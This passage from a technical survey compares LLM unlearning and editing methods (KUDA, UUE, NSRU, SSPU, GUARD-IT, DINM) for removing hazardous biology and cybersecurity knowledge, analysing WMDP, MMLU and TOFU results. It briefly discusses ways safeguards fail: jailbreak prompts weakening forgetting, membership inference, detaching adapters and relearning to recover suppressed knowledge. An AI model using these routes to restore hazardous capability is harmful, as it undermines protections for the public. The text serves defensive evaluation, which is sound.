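| Original model | 0.957 | 0.980 | 0.626 | 0.074 |
| Full NSRU | 0.000 | 0.963 | 0.686 | 0.482 |
| No safe-answer loss | 0.000 | 0.916 | 0.603 | 0.000 |
| No penalty on the old answer | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.627 | 0.872 |
| No retain loss | 0.000 | 0.297 | 0.000 | 0.354 |
| No projection | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.612 | 0.356 |

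A model trained without the penalty on the old answer gave the safe answers far more faithfully than one trained with full NSRU. But when prompted with the start of an old answer, it could still complete most of it, so training it to refuse had left the knowledge almost intact. Adding the penalty reduced extraction to zero but made the safe answers less faithful.

The projection helps, but much less than the retain loss. Removing the projection lowered overlap with retained answers from 0.963 to 0.902, while removing the retain loss and keeping the projection lowered it to 0.297. This fits the coarse estimate of the subspace. If NSRU protects only a small part of what benign text uses, the retain loss has to protect the rest. Relying on a projector alone is therefore risky, especially when the forget loss includes gradient ascent.

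Ju and colleagues also tried a version whose safe answers lacked the opening statement. Its safe-answer score was surprisingly low, at 0.008. A model that gave the refusal without the opening should still match much of the full text, so this version probably failed to learn the refusal at all. They take the result as evidence that the statement is necessary, but it could also reflect unstable training.

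### SSPU and sparse-autoencoder features

SSPU, the sparse-autoencoder method of Wang and colleagues, builds its subspaces from text about the hazard, in this case cybersecurity, instead of from the retain set. The 1,024 features most active on this text define the relevant subspace, and the 1,024 least active define the irrelevant one. A QR decomposition converts each set of feature vectors into perpendicular vectors that span the same space, giving the bases $U_{\text{rel}}$ and $U_{\text{irr}}$.

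The irrelevant directions supply the destination for hazardous text. SSPU draws a random vector $r$, projects it into their subspace and scales the result to length $\gamma$:

$$c=\gamma\,\frac{U_{\text{irr}}U_{\text{irr}}^\top r}{\|U_{\text{irr}}U_{\text{irr}}^\top r\|}.$$

Its forget loss on hazardous text is $\|h(x)-c\|^2$, which differs from RMU's only in the target vector $c$. The features that hardly respond to cybersecurity text include profits, food, churches and the name "Jones", so the loss pushes the activations for hazardous text toward a meaningless mixture of unrelated topics. Wang and colleagues object to RMU's unrestricted random vector because part of it may point along directions relevant to the hazardous topic and weaken the forgetting.

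The relevant directions restrict the weight changes. For each trained matrix, with current weights $p$ and original weights $p_0$, SSPU adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,\big\|(I-U_{\text{rel}}U_{\text{rel}}^\top)(p-p_0)\big\|^2,$$

along with RMU's usual retain loss. Changes along the relevant directions are free, and all others carry a cost. A null-space projector reverses this logic by forbidding the directions that benign text uses and permitting the rest. SSPU permits the directions that hazardous text uses, even if benign text uses them too. Its feature selection filters out many such directions beforehand, but not with the guarantee that a projector gives.

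The penalty is also soft, with a weight $\lambda$ of only 0.0001. Like a retain weight, it cannot stop a strong enough forget gradient from changing the model's weights in any direction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee that unrelated abilities survive.

The geometry has two further problems. Wang and colleagues describe the irrelevant subspace as orthogonal to every relevant direction, but they compute the two bases separately, without enforcing this. Gemma 2 2B's hidden states have 2,304 entries, so two subspaces with about a thousand dimensions each are likely to overlap considerably. The published algorithm also draws a new random vector for each batch. If those vectors average to zero, the targets largely cancel over many batches, and the loss mostly shrinks the hazardous activations towards zero. Using the same vector for every batch, as RMU does, would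 give the activations a fixed, nonzero target.

SSPU did better than RMU on the cybersecurity questions, but the methods differ in both the destination and the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether one or both of these changes helped.

### Freezing useful weights

*Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (2025), a paper from that year's ACL conference, protects individual parts of the MLP blocks instead of directions. It first scores each weight by its importance for ordinary text:

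$$I(W,x)=\big|W\odot\nabla_W\mathcal L(x)\big|,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $\mathcal L(x)$ is the loss on the correct output. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The method averages it over a varied sample of texts, marks the neurons with the highest scores as useful and blocks their gradients during unlearning, so that only the others change.

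Blocking gradients is simpler than projecting them because it needs no eigendecomposition or large projector, and a frozen weight stays fixed under any optimizer. But it can only protect directions along the coordinate axes. Suppose every benign activation is a multiple of $(1,1)$. A projector permits an update along $(1,-1)$, which leaves all benign outputs unchanged. Freezing one of the two weights and changing the other would alter the benign outputs, and freezing both would prevent any edit. Since benign text usually activates many neurons, blocking gradients either does more damage to benign outputs than projection does or leaves less room to remove hazardous knowledge.

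The score can also miss weights that matter, because it measures the effect of deleting a weight, while unlearning may change a weight in either direction and by any amount. A weight that is already zero scores zero even if the loss is very sensitive to it, so the method may leave it free to change.

### The same projection in safety training

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) applies the projection to reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers. In the paper's method, NSPO, the model writes a group of answers to each safety prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. NSPO multiplies the resulting gradient by a projector $P$ built from general-task activations, with a threshold of 0.0005. It drops the usual penalty for moving away from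 the original model because, Niu and colleagues argue, the penalty pulls the model back towards unsafe behaviour. They also prove that the projection never turns a small step against the safety objective. For a gradient $G$, a small step $-\eta GP$ lowers the loss by about $\eta\|GP\|_F^2$, which cannot be negative. The same holds for KUDA's forget loss, though in both cases the improvement is zero if the whole gradient lies in the protected subspace. Unlike KUDA, NSPO trains the model to give safe answers and has no term for removing knowledge.

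## Measuring side effects against fine-tuning-based unlearning

Researchers usually compare projected edits for hazardous knowledge with gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. For toxicity edits, they use DPO as the baseline instead. The hazardous-knowledge tests measure accuracy on WMDP, which should fall to chance, and on MMLU, which should not change. The papers on KUDA, UUE and NSRU each report the best balance between these two scores for their own method, but their results for RMU on the same model differ widely.

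### Reading the two scores together

Both tests offer four answers, so guessing scores about 25% on either. KUDA's removal score already expresses a fall in WMDP accuracy as a share of the distance to guessing. A loss on MMLU needs the same correction. If $m_0$ is the MMLU score before the edit and $m$ the score after it, the share of measurable ability that survives is

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{m-25}{m_0-25}.$$

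When Fang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Zephyr-7B, average WMDP accuracy fell from 51.6% to 26.9%, close to the ideal of 25%, which is the score expected from random guessing. MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.1% to 33.0%. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU too, so the model kept only 24% of its above-chance accuracy. The ratio of the raw scores is 57%, which overstates the ability retained because it includes correct guesses.

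A WMDP score near 25% can also come from a model whose answers no longer depend on the questions. In the biology test of Ju and colleagues, gradient ascent and GradDiff (gradient ascent with a retain loss) both scored 24.04% on WMDP, 26.89% on MMLU and 26.24% on the MMLU subjects closest to biology. In their cybersecurity test, gradient ascent and RMU also had identical scores on all three. Different methods would hardly produce scores identical to two decimal places unless both models answered every question with the same letter. Such a model's score is the share of questions with that correct answer, usually close to 25%, so it is not evidence that the weights have lost the knowledge.

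### The reported scores

Zephyr-7B is the only model for which all three papers report WMDP results. All figures in the table are percentages. The last column uses the formula above, with scores at or below 25% counted as zero.

| Comparison | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUDA | Original | 63.8 | 43.8 | 58.1 | 100 |
| | Gradient ascent | 27.1 | 26.8 | 33.0 | 24 |
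| | NPO | 42.9 | 36.3 | 45.7 | 63 |
| | RMU | 29.2 | 27.9 | 56.9 | 96 |
| | KUDA | 29.9 | 26.8 | 57.1 | 97 |
| UUE | Original | 64.5 | 44.5 | 60.8 | 100 |
| | Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 0 |
| | NPO | 48.2 | 34.1 | 44.0 | 53 |
| | RMU | 40.9 | 30.4 | 42.4 | 49 |
| | UUE | 37.0 | 33.8 | 48.7 | 66 |
| | UUE-L | 35.8 | 33.1 | 49.3 | 68 |
| NSRU, biology | Original | 63.6 | – | 57.7 | 100 |
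| | Gradient ascent | 24.0 | – | 26.9 | 6 |
| | NPO | 24.7 | – | 23.3 | 0 |
| | RMU | 24.7 | – | 23.0 | 0 |
| | NSRU | 27.3 | – | 56.5 | 96 |
| NSRU, cybersecurity | Original | – | 44.7 | 57.7 | 100 |
| | Gradient ascent | – | 26.6 | 23.0 | 0 |
| | NPO | – | 24.9 | 25.8 | 3 |
| | RMU | – | 26.6 | 23.0 | 0 |
| | NSRU | – | 27.7 | 57.5 | 99 |

KUDA and RMU perform about equally in the KUDA comparison. KUDA is 0.7 points worse than RMU on biology, 1.1 better on cybersecurity and 0.2 better on MMLU. Even a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points at this level of accuracy, so these gaps are too small to rank the two methods. Both are far better than gradient ascent and NPO.

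UUE removes much less than KUDA. It leaves biology accuracy 12 points above guessing and loses a third of the measured MMLU ability. In the same comparison, its average WMDP accuracy is only 0.3 points below RMU's, and RMU did better on cybersecurity. UUE's advantage over RMU is its MMLU score, which is 6.3 points higher.

NSRU's results look excellent, but its overall MMLU score differs between the two subjects, so Ju and colleagues must have made a separate edit for each. This is easier than removing both subjects from one model.

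On other models, Fang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, who developed UUE, compared their methods only with RMU or included RMU among the baselines:

| Model | Measure | Original | RMU | KUDA or UUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (KUDA) | Biology | 59.6 | 30.0 | 29.2 |
| | Cybersecurity | 41.9 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| | MMLU | 63.3 | 58.3 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B (KUDA) | Biology | 74.2 | 36.5 | 28.4 |
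| | Cybersecurity | 45.1 | 34.4 | 26.2 |
| | MMLU | 73.0 | 60.0 | 68.9 |
| Phi-1.5B (UUE) | Biology | 53.3 | 45.7 | 40.5 |
| | Cybersecurity | 33.4 | 31.7 | 28.3 |
| | MMLU | 43.9 | 41.0 | 41.6 |
| Yi-34B-Chat (UUE) | Biology | 75.3 | 51.2 | 45.2 |
| | Cybersecurity | 49.7 | 29.0 | 27.4 |
| | MMLU | 72.6 | 70.6 | 71.0 |

KUDA's lead is largest on Qwen3-8B, where it removed more hazardous knowledge and kept almost nine more points on MMLU. Fang and colleagues attribute RMU's poor result to Qwen3's architecture, which has more layers and an extra normalisation step inside attention. The settings may matter just as much, because Fang and colleagues raised KUDA's learning rate for Qwen3 but used baseline settings that earlier papers had chosen for other models. RMU might have improved with a similar adjustment.

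After UUE's edit, Yi-34B-Chat kept almost all of its MMLU score, but it also kept a lot of hazardous biology knowledge. The table omits UUE's results for Llama 3 8B Instruct because the unedited model's biology and cybersecurity scores appear to be swapped.

SSPU, the sparse-autoencoder method, does not fit either table because Wang and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2 2B and removed only cybersecurity knowledge. They report that accuracy on the hazardous questions was 3.22% lower with SSPU than with RMU, their best baseline. Every weight-changing method they compared trained the same matrices in layers 1 to 3. This makes the losses easier to compare, but RMU and the others might have done better with layers chosen for each method.

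### Why the papers disagree about RMU

The three papers report different outcomes for RMU on Zephyr-7B. In KUDA's comparison, RMU removes nearly all the hazardous knowledge with almost no side effects, and the model averages 28.4% on WMDP and scores 56.9% on MMLU. In UUE's comparison, RMU removes less of the knowledge and seriously damages the model, which averages 35.6% on WMDP and scores 42.4% on MMLU. In NSRU's comparison, RMU leaves the model unusable.

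The test questions do not explain the difference, since the unedited model's WMDP scores agree to within about a point across the papers. The averaging method does not explain it either. Fang and colleagues weight the two subjects by their number of questions and Wang and colleagues take a plain mean, but a plain mean would raise KUDA's figure for RMU only from 28.4% to 28.6%.

Part of the MMLU gap may come from the choice of subjects. Wang and colleagues say their MMLU score focuses on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity, whereas Fang and colleagues use MMLU to test general knowledge. NSRU's paper gives separate scores for neighbouring subjects, which average 60.1% for the unedited Zephyr-7B, close to the 60.8% in UUE's comparison.

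In the original WMDP paper's tests, RMU's forerunner CUT damaged performance mainly in virology and computer security. Such a method would score well on an average over all subjects but badly on an average over subjects close to the removed knowledge. RMU's 56.9% and 42.4% could therefore both be accurate measurements of different things.

Biology accuracy after RMU was 29.2% in one paper and 40.9% in the other. Both used the same WMDP questions, so the choice of subjects cannot explain the difference. The two groups probably ran RMU with different settings. RMU's results depend on the layer, the scale of the random target and the weight of the retain loss, and a poor choice of any of these can leave knowledge in place.

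NSRU's figure for RMU, an overall MMLU score of 23.0%, is the hardest to accept because it conflicts with both KUDA's comparison and the original paper's results for CUT. Ju and colleagues say that they followed RMU's original protocol, but their gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO models all collapsed as well, whereas Fang et al. and Wang et al. both found that NPO left Zephyr-7B with an MMLU score of about 45%. NSRU clearly beats the collapsed models, but to show that it beats a well-run RMU, it would have to beat scores like those KUDA reports for RMU, and the difference from those is small.

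The same problem appears on TOFU. When Ju and colleagues used RMU to remove ten invented authors from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, word overlap with the retained answers fell from 0.98 to 0.02. When Wang and colleagues removed the same number from Llama 2 7B, the overlap fell only from 0.98 to 0.88. The difference in models alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

No one has yet run all the methods with equal tuning, so the fairest comparison is between each new method and the best result reported for RMU. By this standard, on Zephyr-7B, KUDA matches RMU, NSRU is promising but on an easier task, and UUE removes clearly less knowledge than RMU.

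### What the projection adds

Comparing KUDA or NSRU with RMU does not isolate the projector's effect, because KUDA and RMU also use different losses, and NSRU and RMU differ in nearly everything. The most direct evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from an experiment by Fang and colleagues that paired each loss with either weighting or projection. Projection improved the MMLU score under KUDA's loss but not under RMU's.

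With weighting alone, the share kept was almost the same for KUDA's loss (83%) and RMU's (81%). Adding projection raised KUDA's share to 92% (or 89%, using the lower of the paper's two scores) and lowered RMU's to 79%. KUDA's advantage in this setting therefore comes from combining its loss with the projector, since neither helped much without the other.

Fang and colleagues report only one result for each combination, so measuring how much of the gain is noise would require repeated runs.

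The experiment also used retain text close to the hazard. The main comparison used WikiText, where the two losses conflict less, so a projector has less conflict to prevent. KUDA led RMU by only 0.2 points in that comparison, which is consistent with this explanation. A projector is probably most useful for protecting knowledge close to the hazard.

The other evidence comes from TOFU, where UUE and NSRU both preserved retained answers less well without their projectors. Wang and colleagues also tested the projector with a poor objective, the one that maximises distance from the strengthened answers. The table gives results for removing ten authors from Llama 2 7B, with word overlap scored from 0 to 1.

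| Method | Projector | Forgotten answers | Retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| NPO | No | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| RMU | No | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Maximising distance | Yes | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| UUE | Yes | 0.48 | 0.89 |

With the poor objective, the projected edit preserved less than RMU without a projector, although it also removed more. It preserved far more than NPO for about the same amount of removal. UUE was best on both measures, but its retained score was only 0.01 above RMU's. The projector helps, but these results, like KUDA's, show that the forget objective matters at least as much.

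### Editors and fine-tuning on the same facts

*Editing as Unlearning* (Li et al., AAAI 2026) directly compares five knowledge editors with four fine-tuning methods under four settings, using Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The models had learned some of the facts in pretraining and others, about TOFU's invented authors, in later fine-tuning. Because a method can forget well by damaging the model, Li and colleagues counted how often each one ranked in the top two for both forgetting and retention.

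Editing methods did better than the fine-tuning methods on knowledge from pretraining but worse on knowledge from fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suggest that models acquire the two kinds of knowledge through different mechanisms, and that editing methods suit pretrained knowledge because they were designed to change pretrained facts.

Language models learn hazardous knowledge such as virology in pretraining, so the TOFU comparisons may understate how well an editor would remove it. However, the pretrained facts in the study were short questions with short answers, while WMDP's forget set contains whole papers. Counting top-two ranks also hides how large the gaps between the methods were.

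Editing alone does not prevent collapse. In tests by Li and colleagues, ROME and MEMIT, two editors without a null-space projector, sometimes left the model unusable. So did gradient ascent and KL, a version of gradient ascent that also penalises changed predictions on retained text. Li and colleagues also tested AlphaEdit, which has a projector, and do not list it among the failures. This is consistent with a projector preventing the worst damage. However, the comparison does not isolate the projector's effect, because AlphaEdit's size penalty may account for much of its advantage.

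### Knowledge close to the hazard

An overall MMLU score can change little even when a model does much worse in a few of the 57 subjects, so developers also need to know how much knowledge related to the removed material survives. Students and security professionals rely on that knowledge.

NSRU has the best published result. It lowered Zephyr-7B's average score on subjects close to the biology questions, such as college biology and genetics, from 64.9% to 63.9%. On subjects close to the cybersecurity questions, the average fell from 55.3% to 52.3%. Ju and colleagues' scores for the cybersecurity-related subjects are all multiples of one third of a percentage point, which suggests a set of about 300 questions. The drop would then be about nine questions, which could be chance. If UUE's MMLU score covers only related topics, UUE did much more damage, since the model kept two thirds of its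 accuracy above the level of guessing.

These averages combine several subjects, so stable scores in genetics could partly hide a large drop in virology like CUT's. Separate scores for each subject would show whether this happened.

Fang and colleagues did not score neighbouring MMLU subjects separately, but they also tested KUDA on MUSE, a benchmark designed so that the retained knowledge is close to the forgotten knowledge. One part is the Harry Potter task, and the other requires the model to forget some BBC news articles and remember others from the same period. The scores measure word overlap with the true answers, from 0 to 100.

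| Method | Novels, forget | Novels, retain | News, forget | News, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8 | 67.0 | 63.4 | 55.0 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 28.9 | 74.4 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.0 | 34.2 | 31.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 27.7 | 44.8 | 54.6 | 41.3 |
| RMU | 30.9 | 58.4 | 32.3 | 39.0 |
| KUDA | 26.7 | 62.0 | 0.3 | 53.1 |

KUDA leads RMU by 14 points on retained news, far more than any difference between them on Zephyr-7B. This comparison is also fairer to RMU than the one on Qwen3, because Fang and colleagues searched a grid of settings for RMU. Their evidence that KUDA protects neighbouring knowledge is therefore stronger when that knowledge is in the retain set than it is for hazardous subjects.

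### Fluency and reasoning

A model can do well on WMDP and MMLU and still write badly, as the conversation test of LLMU showed. The WMDP experiments on KUDA, UUE and NSRU include no comparable test of writing.

Fang and colleagues' TOFU results give some indirect evidence. They measured how varied the words in each reply were, which detects the repetition typical of damaged models. After KUDA removed knowledge of ten authors, the score on retained questions was 96.92, compared with 96.95 before, so ordinary replies evidently remained free of repetition.

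On questions about the forgotten authors, the word overlap between KUDA's replies and the true answers fell to 0.09, whereas a model that had never seen those authors scored 0.40. The replies' similarity in meaning to the original model's was 11 out of 100, compared with 74 for the model that had never seen the authors. These gaps suggest that KUDA does not behave as if it had never met the forgotten data, as Fang and colleagues conclude it does. A model without that data still gives a plausible, if wrong, answer, while KUDA's replies seem to be unrelated to the question or incoherent. Its score of 0.3 on forgotten news, where ignorance alone would give 33.3, is further evidence of this. The paper does not report the repetition measure for these replies.

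Incoherent answers to a question about enhancing a pathogen may be acceptable. They would be more of a problem if they also appeared for harmless questions on the same subject, because a user could get them without any warning that the model had been edited. NSRU avoids some of this incoherence by training the model to give a written refusal.

The combined utility score on TOFU also doesn't reflect a drop in accuracy on real-world facts. KUDA left the score almost unchanged, at 75.6 compared with 75.9. But when a separate model judged whether replies about real-world facts contained the true answer, the share that did fell from 88.0% to 80.3%. This measure may be unstable, since the model that had never seen the forgotten authors scored only 71.8%, but the drop is worth checking in a larger test.

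Reasoning has received even less attention. MMLU includes mathematics questions, but a model answers them with a single letter and doesn't have to write out a solution. Llama 3 8B's GSM8K score fell sharply after thousands of AlphaEdit updates, which shows that editing with a projector can still seriously harm reasoning. SSPU's evaluation sets a better standard because it includes MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Adding these tests and a conversation test to the WMDP comparisons would take little extra work.

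### Running time

Fang and colleagues timed the methods on Zephyr-7B over ten epochs, or passes through the forget set, using two graphics cards, but their final KUDA edit of this model needed only one epoch. In the table, the one-epoch times for KUDA are sums of the stages they measured separately, and those for the other methods are a tenth of the ten-epoch times.

| Method | Ten epochs | One epoch |
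|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 4 h 8 min | 25 min |
| NPO | 4 h 31 min | 27 min |
| RMU | 55 min | 5 min |
| KUDA, layers already chosen | 1 h 12 min | 18 min |
| KUDA, with causal tracing | 3 h 22 min | 2 h 29 min |

Over ten epochs, KUDA is faster than gradient ascent even with causal tracing included, which Fang and colleagues present as evidence of its efficiency. Over one epoch, it takes six times as long, because tracing, collecting the retain activations and decomposing them take about 2 hours and 23 minutes regardless of the number of epochs. KUDA with tracing is therefore faster than gradient ascent only after about eight epochs.

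KUDA saves time over gradient ascent by training four layers instead of the whole model. RMU does the same without a projector and is faster than KUDA at any number of epochs. With the layers already chosen, a one-epoch run takes about 18 minutes with KUDA and about five with RMU, mainly because KUDA has to build and apply the projector.

These differences are small compared with the time tuning takes. A developer searching for KUDA's threshold can reuse the same eigenvectors in every trial, because a new threshold only changes which eigenvectors go into the projector. Each trial then takes about six minutes of training on Zephyr-7B, plus the time to rerun WMDP and MMLU.

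## Testing whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed

A model can score low on WMDP and keep its MMLU score whether its hazardous knowledge was removed or only suppressed. The difference matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model, compress it or examine its internals.

### What would count as removal

Any capable model can learn virology from virology papers, so no edit can rule out relearning. A workable standard is that the edited model should relearn hazardous knowledge no faster than a similar model that was never trained on it.

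A relearning test measures part of this. If $a_0$ is the accuracy before the edit, $a_e$ the accuracy after it and $a_r$ the accuracy after brief retraining, then

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{a_r-a_e}{a_0-a_e}.$$

Suppose an edit lowers accuracy from 64% to 27% and retraining brings it back to 55%. The share recovered is 76%, but some of that may be new learning. To separate the two, a researcher would give the same retraining to the unedited model and to a model that never saw the data. If these end at $o_r$ and $n_r$, the edited model's head start is

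$$\frac{a_r-n_r}{o_r-n_r}.$$

With $o_r=65$ and $n_r=40$, the head start is 60%. A head start of 0% would mean that the edit removed the knowledge, and 100% would mean that it made no difference to someone willing to retrain the model.

The available tests differ in how much a good result proves. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. **Answers.** The edited model fails questions about the forget set. This includes adversarial prompts, membership inference (which estimates from a model's predictions whether it trained on a given text) and comparisons with the answers of a model that never saw the data.
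2. **Low precision.** The model still fails after the researcher stores its weights with fewer bits.
3. **Probes.** A simple classifier cannot read the answers from the model's internal activations.
4. **Relearning.** Brief retraining recovers little of the lost accuracy.
5. **Relearning with a reference model.** The edited model relearns no faster than one that never saw the data.

A probe can wrongly indicate that knowledge removal failed, because activations may carry information that the model cannot use. It can also miss remaining knowledge stored in a form that its classifier cannot read. Relearning is less likely to miss this knowledge because it lets the whole model adapt.

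### A model that forgets with no weight changed

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARD-IT, which changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves every weight as it was. The weights certainly still hold the knowledge, so GUARD-IT is a useful control for these tests.

Before deployment, they sort the forget set into clusters by topic and average the model's activations over each cluster. When a prompt arrives, a small separate encoder compares it with the clusters. If none is similar enough, the model runs normally. Otherwise GUARD-IT averages the stored activations of the matching clusters into a vector $p$ and removes its component along $r$, the average activation on the retain set:

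$$v=p-\frac{p\cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\,r.$$

This resembles a null-space projection with a single protected direction. GUARD-IT then rescales $v$ to the typical length of an activation, giving $\hat v$, and turns the current activation $h$ away from it without changing its length:

$$h'=\|h\|\,\frac{h-\alpha\hat v}{\|h-\alpha\hat v\|}.$$

On Zephyr-7B, this lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, but accuracy on MMLU only from 58.9% to 58.05%. The model lost 92% of its above-chance accuracy on the hazardous questions and kept 97% of it on MMLU. KUDA's corresponding figures for cybersecurity on the same model are 90% and 97%. A model with all its original weights can therefore score low on WMDP and keep its MMLU score nearly unchanged, so these scores cannot show that the knowledge was removed.

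GUARD-IT also passes a stricter test when it has only two authors to forget. The test, TOFU's forget quality, compares the model with a retrained one, and a probability above 0.05 counts as a pass. GUARD-IT scored 0.77 on Llama 3.2 1B and 0.92 on the 3B model, while UUE's best result, on a different model, was 0.054. However, two authors provide so few questions that the test could easily miss a real difference. With ten authors, GUARD-IT's score on the 1B model fell to 0.0014, which is a fail.

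The effect does not come from refusals. When Turani and colleagues kept the same gate but had it add an instruction to refuse, the forget-quality score for two authors fell to 0.003. The instruction hardly changed the probability that the model assigned to the old answers, whereas turning the activations lowered it. Suppression can therefore make the old answers less probable without changing the weights.

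GUARD-IT's forgetting also held when the model was compressed to 8 and 4 bits. Turani and colleagues compute its vectors from the compressed model, so compression has no weight change to undo. Seven families of jailbreak prompts weakened the forgetting somewhat. They lowered the share of forget questions that triggered the gate from 86% to 74%, but overlap with the forgotten answers was still lower than with the gate off (0.37 versus 0.63).

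A membership inference attack's AUC is the probability that it ranks a training text above an unseen one, so 0.5 is chance. Before unlearning, five attacks scored close to 1. With GUARD-IT active, four of them fell to about 0.25, because the forgotten texts now looked less familiar than texts the model had never seen. An attacker who knows to reverse the ranking would score about 0.75. Suppressing too much can therefore reveal which texts were unlearned, just as suppressing too little can.

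### What the edits leave in place

The construction of a null-space constrained edit gives a reason to expect suppression even before any test. An input-side edit changes $W$ to $W'=W+\tilde DP$, and since $P(I-P)=0$,

$$W'(I-P)=W(I-P).$$

The matrix treats everything in the protected subspace exactly as it did before. For a hazardous activation $k_f$, the output splits into two parts:

$$W'k_f=W(I-P)k_f+W'Pk_f.$$

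The edit can change only the second part, so the first stays as it was. In the three-entry example with one free direction, the hazardous activation $(1,0.6,0.8)$ originally gave an output of 3.4. The strictest edit brought the output to 0 by changing the third weight from 1 to −3.25, so that its contribution of −2.6 cancelled the 2.6 that still came from the first two weights. Most of what produced the old output remained, so a rephrased prompt without the third component still gave 2.6.

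How far this applies to a real model depends on how much of the hazardous activation lies in the protected subspace, which a developer can measure directly. If that share is small, the edit may change nearly all of the matrix's output on hazardous text, and the argument is much weaker at that layer.

KUDA also leaves whole layers unchanged. On Zephyr-7B, it edits one matrix in each of four layers, about 3% of the model's weights. Every activation below layer 6 is identical to the original for any prompt, so a probe trained on the original model would work equally well there. Causal tracing found some of its strongest effects in layers 3 to 6, so some of the relevant knowledge may be stored below the edit or at its lower edge. If Fang and colleagues are right that the earliest of these layers handle generic features, those layers hold material the model uses to recall virology but not the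 virology itself. Something is certain to remain because of how the edit is constructed, but only a test can show whether it is enough to rebuild the knowledge.

NSRU is more exposed to this argument because it edits only attention. If the MLP blocks store facts, it removes none of them.

#### Moving information and destroying it

UUE sends each forget output towards its opposite, and in the simplest case this loses no information. Suppose there is one forget output $m$, it lies entirely in the free directions, the correction $\delta$ is zero and the size penalty is negligible. The adapter is then

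$$U=I-\frac{2mm^\top}{\|m\|^2}.$$

This is a reflection, which maps different outputs to different outputs and preserves all distances, so a new linear probe could separate them as well as before. The general adapter is not a reflection, but it is still invertible unless one of its eigenvalues is exactly zero. Later layers fail to use the reflected output because they were not trained on outputs in that form. KUDA's forget loss also cannot distinguish erased knowledge from suppressed knowledge, because it measures how far a hidden state has turned from its old direction. If training applied the same 90-degree rotation to all hazardous states, their similarity to the originals would be zero, but the differences between them would all remain.

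ZeroUnlearn and ProFS delete directions from a matrix's output, which destroys information because two outputs that differ only along a deleted direction become identical. The loss is small with ProFS, however, because it deletes only a few directions per layer and other parts of the model can still write along them. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 experiments by Lo, Cohen and Barez in which concepts were directly removed from models, but the models soon represented them again using neurons with similar meanings.

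#### The detachable adapter and closed models

UUE stores the whole edit in adapters, and Wang and colleagues state that removing an adapter restores the block's original computation. Someone with the weights could therefore remove the adapters and recover all of the original ability. Wang and colleagues criticise methods that steer an unchanged model from outside because adversarial queries may still reach the knowledge, but UUE also leaves the original weights unchanged and differs mainly in acting inside the network. Multiplying the adapter into $W$ would make it harder to detach, though the result would still need a relearning test.

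These objections are not serious when users never have access to the weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the adapter in place, and users see only the model's replies. Reversibility is then an advantage, because the company can inspect an edit, correct it, or withdraw it if it damages legitimate work. Turani and colleagues present GUARD-IT as a method for such closed models that complements weight-level removal but does not replace it. Suppression is enough in this setting if it withstands the prompts that users can send.

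Two cases weaken this answer. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through a paid service, so customers can retrain it without having the weights. Anyone who steals the weights has the same access as someone who downloads a public model. A developer worried about either case needs evidence from relearning tests.

### DINM's claim to change toxic parameters

Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that DPO only bypasses the toxic parameters, while DINM, their single-layer editor for toxicity, permanently changes them. The claim about DPO fits Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO leaves the toxic value vectors in place. The claim about DINM is true in the literal sense that DINM trains the output matrix $W$ of the layer it identifies as toxic, which changes the columns of $W$.

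The size of the change is limited, however. DINM tunes $W$ on one adversarial prompt with a safe reply and on one harmless question. Nothing below $W$ changes during training, so the activations $k_t$ at these tokens stay fixed. With plain gradient descent, the total update is

$$D=\sum_t g_tk_t^\top,$$

where $g_t$ collects the error signals at token $t$. If an activation is orthogonal to every $k_t$, then $Dk=0$ and the matrix treats it as before. A few hundred training tokens can alter at most a few hundred of the 11,008 input directions in Llama 2 7B. An optimizer such as Adam loosens this limit because it rescales each entry separately, but the training data still contain only one example of harmful behaviour.

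DINM nevertheless changes replies to almost every prompt, as Lu and colleagues found when they compared the edited model's answers to harmless instructions with the original model's. This is probably because all prompts share large components of their activations, and the update acts along those. If so, the edit pushes the model towards apologising in general, which could produce safe replies to new attacks without changing what the model knows about the harmful subjects.

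The safe-reply scores don't distinguish between these explanations because they measure only the models' answers. A fair test would be to bring a DINM model and a DPO model to the same level of safety, retrain both briefly in the same way and compare how much harmful behaviour returns. If DINM has changed the parameters responsible, a clearly smaller share of that behaviour should return in the DINM model. Without that comparison, the claim that DINM's changes are more permanent than DPO's is a hypothesis.

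### The checks on KUDA and UUE

Fang and colleagues describe KUDA as removing knowledge, but the mechanism they describe is closer to suppression, because later layers can no longer effectively use the associations in the altered hidden states. They tested robustness with membership inference, adversarial prompts and low precision.

The membership test used the novels and news articles from MUSE. Its leakage score is 0 for a model that never trained on the forget set and rises as a model differs from that one in either direction. KUDA reduced the score from 56.7 to 16.6 on the novels and from 99.8 to 20.1 on the news, leaving 29% and 20% of the original score. RMU left 36% on the novels and 94% on the news. KUDA was much more consistent than RMU across the two datasets, but it did not reach 0 on either.

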